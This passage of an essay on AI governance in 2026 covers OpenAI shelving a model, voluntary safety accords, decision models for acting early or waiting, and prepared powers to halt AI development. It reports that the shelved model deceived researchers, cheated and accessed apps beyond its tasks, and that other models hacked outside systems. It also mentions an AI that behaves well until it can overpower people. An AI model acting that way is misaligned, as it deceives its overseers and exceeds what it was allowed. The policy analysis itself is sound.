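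On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell short on safety. In tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI gave up a valuable product, since it had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

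This decision is the best example in the record of a proportionate response, because OpenAI acted on evidence about a particular model before the public could use it. The two pauses came only after something had gone wrong. All three decisions depended on the company's judgement, and no law would have stopped it from deciding otherwise. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving the earlier model.

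### Accords without penalties

American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by 10 August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A few days earlier, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had also hacked an outside system, after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. Several companies had now made the same kind of mistake, which gave Congress a reason to legislate for the whole industry.

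The White House acted first, with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

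By the end of December 2026, the accord's first deadline, each company is to form a team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

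A company could therefore keep every promise on time without anyone completing an audit. Even so, the accord lets outsiders notice if a company does nothing, since they can ask in January who its auditor is. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The federal government's review of new models is also voluntary, and by August the government had not published the details.

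International agreements were no firmer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

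The United States and China have begun to talk about the risks of AI. In 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to share information about AI's dangers and to coordinate on safety, though Trump told reporters after the meeting that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that after the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These talks could make a later treaty easier, but so far neither country has accepted a limit on its own companies.

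The table compares the main measures. For rules, the third column counts to the date when the duties began.

| Measure | Binding? | Time since the event that prompted concern | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Yes | 11 months after ChatGPT | Proportionate, then reversed |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | Yes, with fines from August 2026 | 32 months after ChatGPT | Proportionate in design, but late |
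| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Yes | 37 months after ChatGPT | Late and fairly light |
| US–China agreement to share information, September 2026 | No | 9 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Quick, but too vague to assess |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | 10 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Quick, but weak |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | 16 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure | Quick, but weak |

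Some of the later measures may have been in preparation before the Hugging Face incident, so the table may make governments look faster than they were. The contrast is still large. Leaders signed voluntary agreements within weeks because nobody had to settle who would inspect the companies or what would happen to one that broke its commitments, which are questions that take legislatures years.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to act urgently by agreeing on safeguards now and "strengthening rules as capabilities evolve". It proposes requiring developers, and the businesses that run their models, to secure the systems they control. A company that asks for regulation may still lobby against a particular bill, but politicians can no longer say that the whole industry opposes binding rules.

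### The 2023 prediction so far

The table sets the main parts of Barnett's prediction beside the record.

| What Barnett expected | Record by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People would take AI risk seriously before a disaster | Governments, researchers and most of the public were worried while the harm was still small | Came true |
| Researchers would be able to show how particular models fail | Investigators published detailed evidence from OpenAI's and the UK institute's incidents | Came true |
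| People would not shrug off a frightening incident | OpenAI changed its practices within weeks, and the White House reached an accord within ten | Largely true so far |
| Governments would tighten the rules as AI improved | The EU and California did; the US federal government revoked its main rule | Mixed |
| Hasty rules would be a bigger problem than missing ones | Europe proposed delaying some duties, and Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety | Not so far |
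| US rules would sensibly address deceptive models before 2035 | No such federal rules exist | Undecided |

Public opinion has moved furthest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a survey published in October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. Congress has not passed a law in response, so federal law probably doesn't simply follow public opinion.

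Several things could explain why Congress has not acted. People can think that AI is moving too fast and still vote on prices or immigration, and the poll question did not measure how much they care. The president thinks the fears are overblown and can veto a bill. Congress has also had little time since the summer, and in earlier cases it acted within months only when it already had a bill well under way. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a better test.

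The US federal government's record is the strongest evidence against Barnett's prediction. Developers of the largest models had a binding federal duty to report their safety tests in 2024 but no equivalent duty in 2026, when models were far more capable and there had been several serious incidents. A proportionate response would have strengthened the duty. Europe and California fit the prediction better, but the companies that caused the summer's incidents are American, and one state cannot negotiate with China or easily control what companies do elsewhere.

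Barnett's forecast for 2035, a 60% to 90% chance of sensible US rules on deceptive models, can't be judged yet. If the chance of such rules were the same every year, three years without them would lower those figures to about 48% and 81%. But the yearly chance is probably higher now than in 2023 because of the public's mood and the incidents, so Barnett need not lower his estimate by that much.

Even if Barnett's forecast comes true, society may not have responded in proportion. Congress might do nothing until 2029 and then pass a very strict law within weeks of a disaster. The forecast would be correct, but policy would have changed in a burst, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. A government that tightened its rules in stages, without waiting for another disaster, would be better evidence for Barnett. The White House could provide that evidence in 2027 by making the accord binding and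 requiring the auditors to publish their findings.

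## Wait for evidence, act early, or prepare powers in advance?

If the White House wants to make the September accord binding in 2027, it will have to write the rules before anyone knows how dangerous that year's models are. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change the course of a new technology but cannot foresee what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the *Collingridge dilemma*.

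The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar *evidence dilemma*. Governments that act on early, thin evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when a danger appears suddenly.

A government can face the problem of late evidence without the problem of difficult control. If a company could withdraw a model from every user overnight, the model would stay easy to control, but proof of danger might still arrive after the damage. Waiting can also make regulation politically harder. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany warns that legislators who act late may face newly rich people ready to capture the regulatory process.

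Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could detect and correct easily, because he did not think better prediction would resolve the dilemma.

### A worked decision

Suppose that acting early costs 2 units and certainly prevents a loss of 100. Waiting costs nothing at first. The danger is real with probability *p*, and if it is, a late response works with probability *q*. The expected loss from waiting is

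100 × *p* × (1 − *q*)

Let *p* be 0.1. If a late response works 90% of the time, waiting has an expected loss of 1, so the government should wait. If a late response works half the time, the expected loss is 5, so the government should act early, even though the danger is no more likely.

The government could also prepare. Suppose it can spend 0.5 now on inspectors, legal powers and rehearsals that raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.9.

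| Choice | Cost now | Expected loss later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait without preparing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Prepare, then wait | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The formula multiplies the chance that the danger is real (*p*) by the chance that a late response fails, so the two matter equally. Public arguments about AI are mostly about *p*. But someone who thinks the danger is 4% likely to be real and a late response is 25% likely to work should act early, while someone who puts those chances at 15% and 90% should wait.

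A late response works only if officials see the danger in time, agree that it is real, have the power to act, and take effective action. If each of these four steps has an 85% chance of success, the response works only about 52% of the time. OpenAI failed at the first step before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff did not understand what the early signs meant.

With these costs, acting early is better than preparing and then waiting when *p* is above 15%. At Irving's estimate of 50%, preparing and then waiting has a total cost of 5.5, compared with 2 for acting early. This may be why people who all favour preparation still disagree about whether it is enough.

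The example also makes early action look better than it is by assuming that it always works. If an early rule has only a 70% chance of stopping the danger, the total loss from acting early is 5, the same as from waiting unprepared. Early rules do sometimes fail. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

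### What economic models add

In the example, the government learns all at once whether the danger is real. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns gradually. In their model, businesses in many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. The harm can be irreversible, because some sectors that have switched may be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

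The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Businesses left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage.

Waiting helps if people learn about the technology simply as time passes, but if they learn mainly by using it, a slow start also slows the learning. For this reason, faster adoption is generally better in a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans, according to the summary in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026). The model is a formal version of the argument for iterative deployment.

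Acemoglu and Lensman also treat years without a disaster as evidence of safety, which suits some dangers better than others. Suppose a danger, if real, has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year. Five years without one would then lower a 10% estimate that the danger is real to about 3.5%. But if the danger is an AI system that behaves well until it can overpower people, five such years should barely change the estimate. The model therefore applies better to misuse and accidents than to a takeover.

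*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, models a race in which companies decide once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. The model does not include learning. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, probably because the winner keeps the prize while everyone shares the danger. If so, waiting has a downside even before a disaster, because competing companies take more risk in the meantime than a single careful planner would.

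Gan's own model covers how much safety research a company should do during takeoff, when it should do it, and who should bear the burden. At full speed, the company puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Takeoff then lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If a regulator moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. Customers lose services worth about two months of what they would have received on average during takeoff. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%.

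These results are more alike than they look. If *H* is the danger added up over the whole of takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

The fall from 75% to 51% corresponds to a drop in *H* from 1.39 to 0.71, and the fall from 25% to 14% to a drop from 0.29 to 0.15. In both cases, early safety research removes nearly half of the accumulated danger, because what researchers learn in the first month reduces the danger in every later month, while what they learn in the last month protects almost nobody.

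All these percentages describe a scenario. The length of takeoff and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. Gan also assumes that learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. Under this assumption, spending 5% of the company's computing power on safety produces as much learning at the start of takeoff as at the end, so early research needs less computing power for the same result because the company's total grows eightfold during takeoff. The case for starting early weakens if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve.

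It is sometimes better to take computing power for safety work from capability research than from customers. This delays better models, but the delay is shorter when research already uses a large share of the computing power. One leading company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

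Slowing down can also add risk in this model. Some of the risk comes with each gain in capability, however quickly the company makes it. The rest builds up every month that an AI system is in use, so a company that spends longer at a dangerous level of capability accumulates more risk. Gan points to work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who showed that faster technological development can lower total risk when staying at the current level of technology is unsafe. A slowdown therefore lowers total risk only if it produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the extra months of exposure.

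### What would anyone have done with more time in 2023?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks that year's models were too weak to make a pause worthwhile. He argues that they could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among common reasons against slowing, the more general view that safety work is probably most useful just before someone builds the dangerous system.

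The comparison with bacteria goes too far. The standard method of training models on human feedback dates from 2017, when researchers tried it on simulated robots and old video games. Those systems were far weaker than GPT-4, yet companies still use methods derived from it. Amodei is probably right that researchers learn more from an average month of alignment work today. In Gan's terms, the dispute is about whether safety research has become productive fast enough to make up for starting late.

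Governments can start preparing their institutions before any model can deceive people. Winter and Bullock argue that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible, lawful powers. They think that if it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed.

An institution as slow as Congress gains more than most from starting early. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared American politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take years to act, and AI's early effects were too unclear to design detailed policy around, so advocates looked for steps that would "preserve optionality".

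If people could choose between them, a year of delay in 2027 would be worth more than a year of delay in 2023. Legislators could use either year, but alignment researchers would have powerful models to study only in 2027. The argument for delaying early is that a later pause may be unavailable or too short. For example, an agency that needs four years to become competent would have been ready in 2027 if it had started in 2023. If it starts in 2027, it will still need three more years after a one-year pause.

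However, the agency could have started in 2023 without any slowdown. Amodei can therefore be right that a pause would have achieved little, even though governments wasted valuable years. The American record supports this reading, since the federal government spent part of that period creating a reporting duty that it then revoked. It was not using the time it had, so another six months would have done little.

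### Could a pause last for ever?

Even a pause that works perfectly delays whatever good a safe and powerful AI would do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses Bostrom's 2026 analysis of this delay. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen and improve their lives. Under those assumptions, a slowdown of at most a few years is worthwhile, but one of a decade or more is not.

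A rough calculation shows why. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could save nearly all of them, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of superintelligence killing everyone by almost one percentage point to make up for the deaths in that year. The first year of extra safety work might easily do that, but the tenth probably would not. People who also give weight to future generations should accept a longer delay, since they would count extinction as a far greater loss.

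Others fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026), in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI advances because chips get cheaper and investors keep spending more. Chips get cheaper through slow, general progress, but investment depends on momentum, so wolajacy expects a pause to drive investors away and start a long AI winter. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

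Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that people were unlikely to stop AI and then fail to restart it for an extremely long time. She compares this worry to that of a burning man who refuses to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, and that the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with the stakes of too little.

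In the worked example, this dispute can decide whether pausing is better than waiting unprepared, which leads to a loss of 5. Suppose a pause leads to a loss of 2 if it ends on time and 100 if it never ends. Pausing is then better only if the chance of a permanent pause is below about 3%. If an overlong pause instead delays AI by some years and leads to a loss of 10, pausing is better as long as the chance of overrunning is below about 37%.

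wolajacy's own argument fits the second case better. If investment collapsed, chips would still improve. Should the computing power that a dollar buys double every two and a half years, a tenfold increase would take a little over eight years. That is a long delay, but it isn't "never".

Nuclear power is the best evidence for the fear of overregulation. Winter and Bullock write that overregulation arguably held it back, and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented. Grace's claim that the stakes of overregulation are tiny is therefore too strong as a general rule. But nuclear power did not disappear, and some countries kept building reactors while others stopped.

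### Powers prepared in advance

Carlsmith thinks the case is strongest for having the option to slow AI if better evidence shows that safety requires it, which he calls "building the brakes". Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he wants governments to build the technical, institutional and legal means to stop, and to verify that others have stopped, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Like Carlsmith, he distinguished having this "off-switch" from using it.

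In Winter and Bullock's version, *radical optionality*, governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the money many times over. This overstates the case, because spending that doesn't raise *q* is worth nothing and the gain from raising it is limited. In the worked example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 is worth 4 units, which is still eight times the assumed cost.

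A *dormant legal authority* is a power that a legislature grants now but that officials can use only after a defined event. Skladany proposes laws of this kind for many effects of AI. For example, higher unemployment benefits would begin automatically if jobs disappeared, and stricter safety duties would apply if models became more powerful. Companies would know the consequences in advance. Unlike a company's voluntary if-then commitments, the duties would cover everyone and carry penalties.

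Powers prepared in advance can save time. When the British government ordered its lockdown in March 2020, ministers used a 1984 public health act to give it legal force in England within three days. American stock exchanges have an even faster rule, which automatically stops trading for 15 minutes if share prices fall 7% in a day. There had been no market-wide halt since 1997, but in March 2020 the rule stopped trading four times in ten days.

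Reporting duties help officials know when to use a power. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule to implement President Biden's order would also have required companies to report how they protected their models' weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that reporting would take one email every few months from each of about five companies. They also propose protecting employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if managing such risks is part of their job. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would go further by covering reports of substantial dangers even if nobody had broken a law.

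*Tested halt procedures* should specify who can order a halt, which work stops, what staff do with a half-trained model and who confirms that everything has stopped. OpenAI can now cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds, but a government has to be able to reach the right person and check the result. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years. A regulator could likewise order AI companies to rehearse an unannounced halt, though this would briefly interrupt their work. The rehearsal might also show whether warnings reach the people who can act on them.

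Prepared powers could also help between countries. Carlsmith questions the common view that rivals will race whatever the other side does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country has a reason to race as well. But if the rival goes slowly, racing raises the danger from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to go slowly too. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, because each hunter will wait for the stag only if the others do. Cooperation is easier if a country can show that it has a working brake on AI development and can check its rival's. Carlsmith acknowledges that cooperation fails if one government does not believe in the danger.

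Carlsmith also prefers repeated pauses to a single long one, which would rely on researchers solving the problem once and for all. In the system he favors, development would stop at each new level of capability until developers met a safety standard, and then continue. This would require people who can approve a model as well as people who can stop one.

### Powers that officials abuse or never use

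A president could abuse a power to halt AI by using it to punish a company that had criticised the government or to help a favoured rival. Legislators cannot foresee every use of a broad power. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies, which does not mention tariffs, to tax imports from most of the world. Emergency powers can also outlast the crisis that justified them.

Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and that it is reasonable to worry about giving them broad control over such an important technology. They would limit what each agency can do and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. White House oversight gives little protection if the president abuses the power, so most of the protection would have to come from courts and Congress. Reporting duties are much less risky than a power to halt, and a legislature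 can impose them first. International brakes raise the greatest concern. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many versions would concentrate control over AI in a few hands or let authoritarian states gain ground.

Strict limits can instead leave a power unused. Britain's 2004 emergencies law requires Parliament to approve new regulations within seven days, and the regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers did not use it against Covid, arguing that other laws were sufficient. Officials who can choose between two powers may choose the one with fewer checks, or use neither if they fear blame for a false alarm.

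An automatic trigger avoids that hesitation but can provoke a rush. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in the first four trading days, as investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended it. AI companies might similarly hurry to finish a training run before an approaching legal threshold applied.

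Triggers also go out of date. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that agencies often fail to make such updates because their procedures have become too burdensome, and that large technology companies are well placed to capture the process.

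Restrictions on AI development may also become less effective over time, even if the law doesn't change. Governments can track chips more easily than ideas, as Carlsmith notes, so research into better methods may continue during a halt. If 1% of the world's AI chips escaped the halt and methods became ten times as efficient, those chips could do the work that 10% of the supply does today.

The greatest difficulty in December 2026 may be lack of time. Winter and Bullock published their proposal in April, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and they acknowledge that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an agency that takes several years to build will be too late. Governments could still introduce reporting duties and rehearse halts within months. But if those measures raised *q* only from 0.5 to 0.7, acting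 early would again be the better choice in the worked example, with a loss of 2 compared with 3.5 for preparing and waiting.
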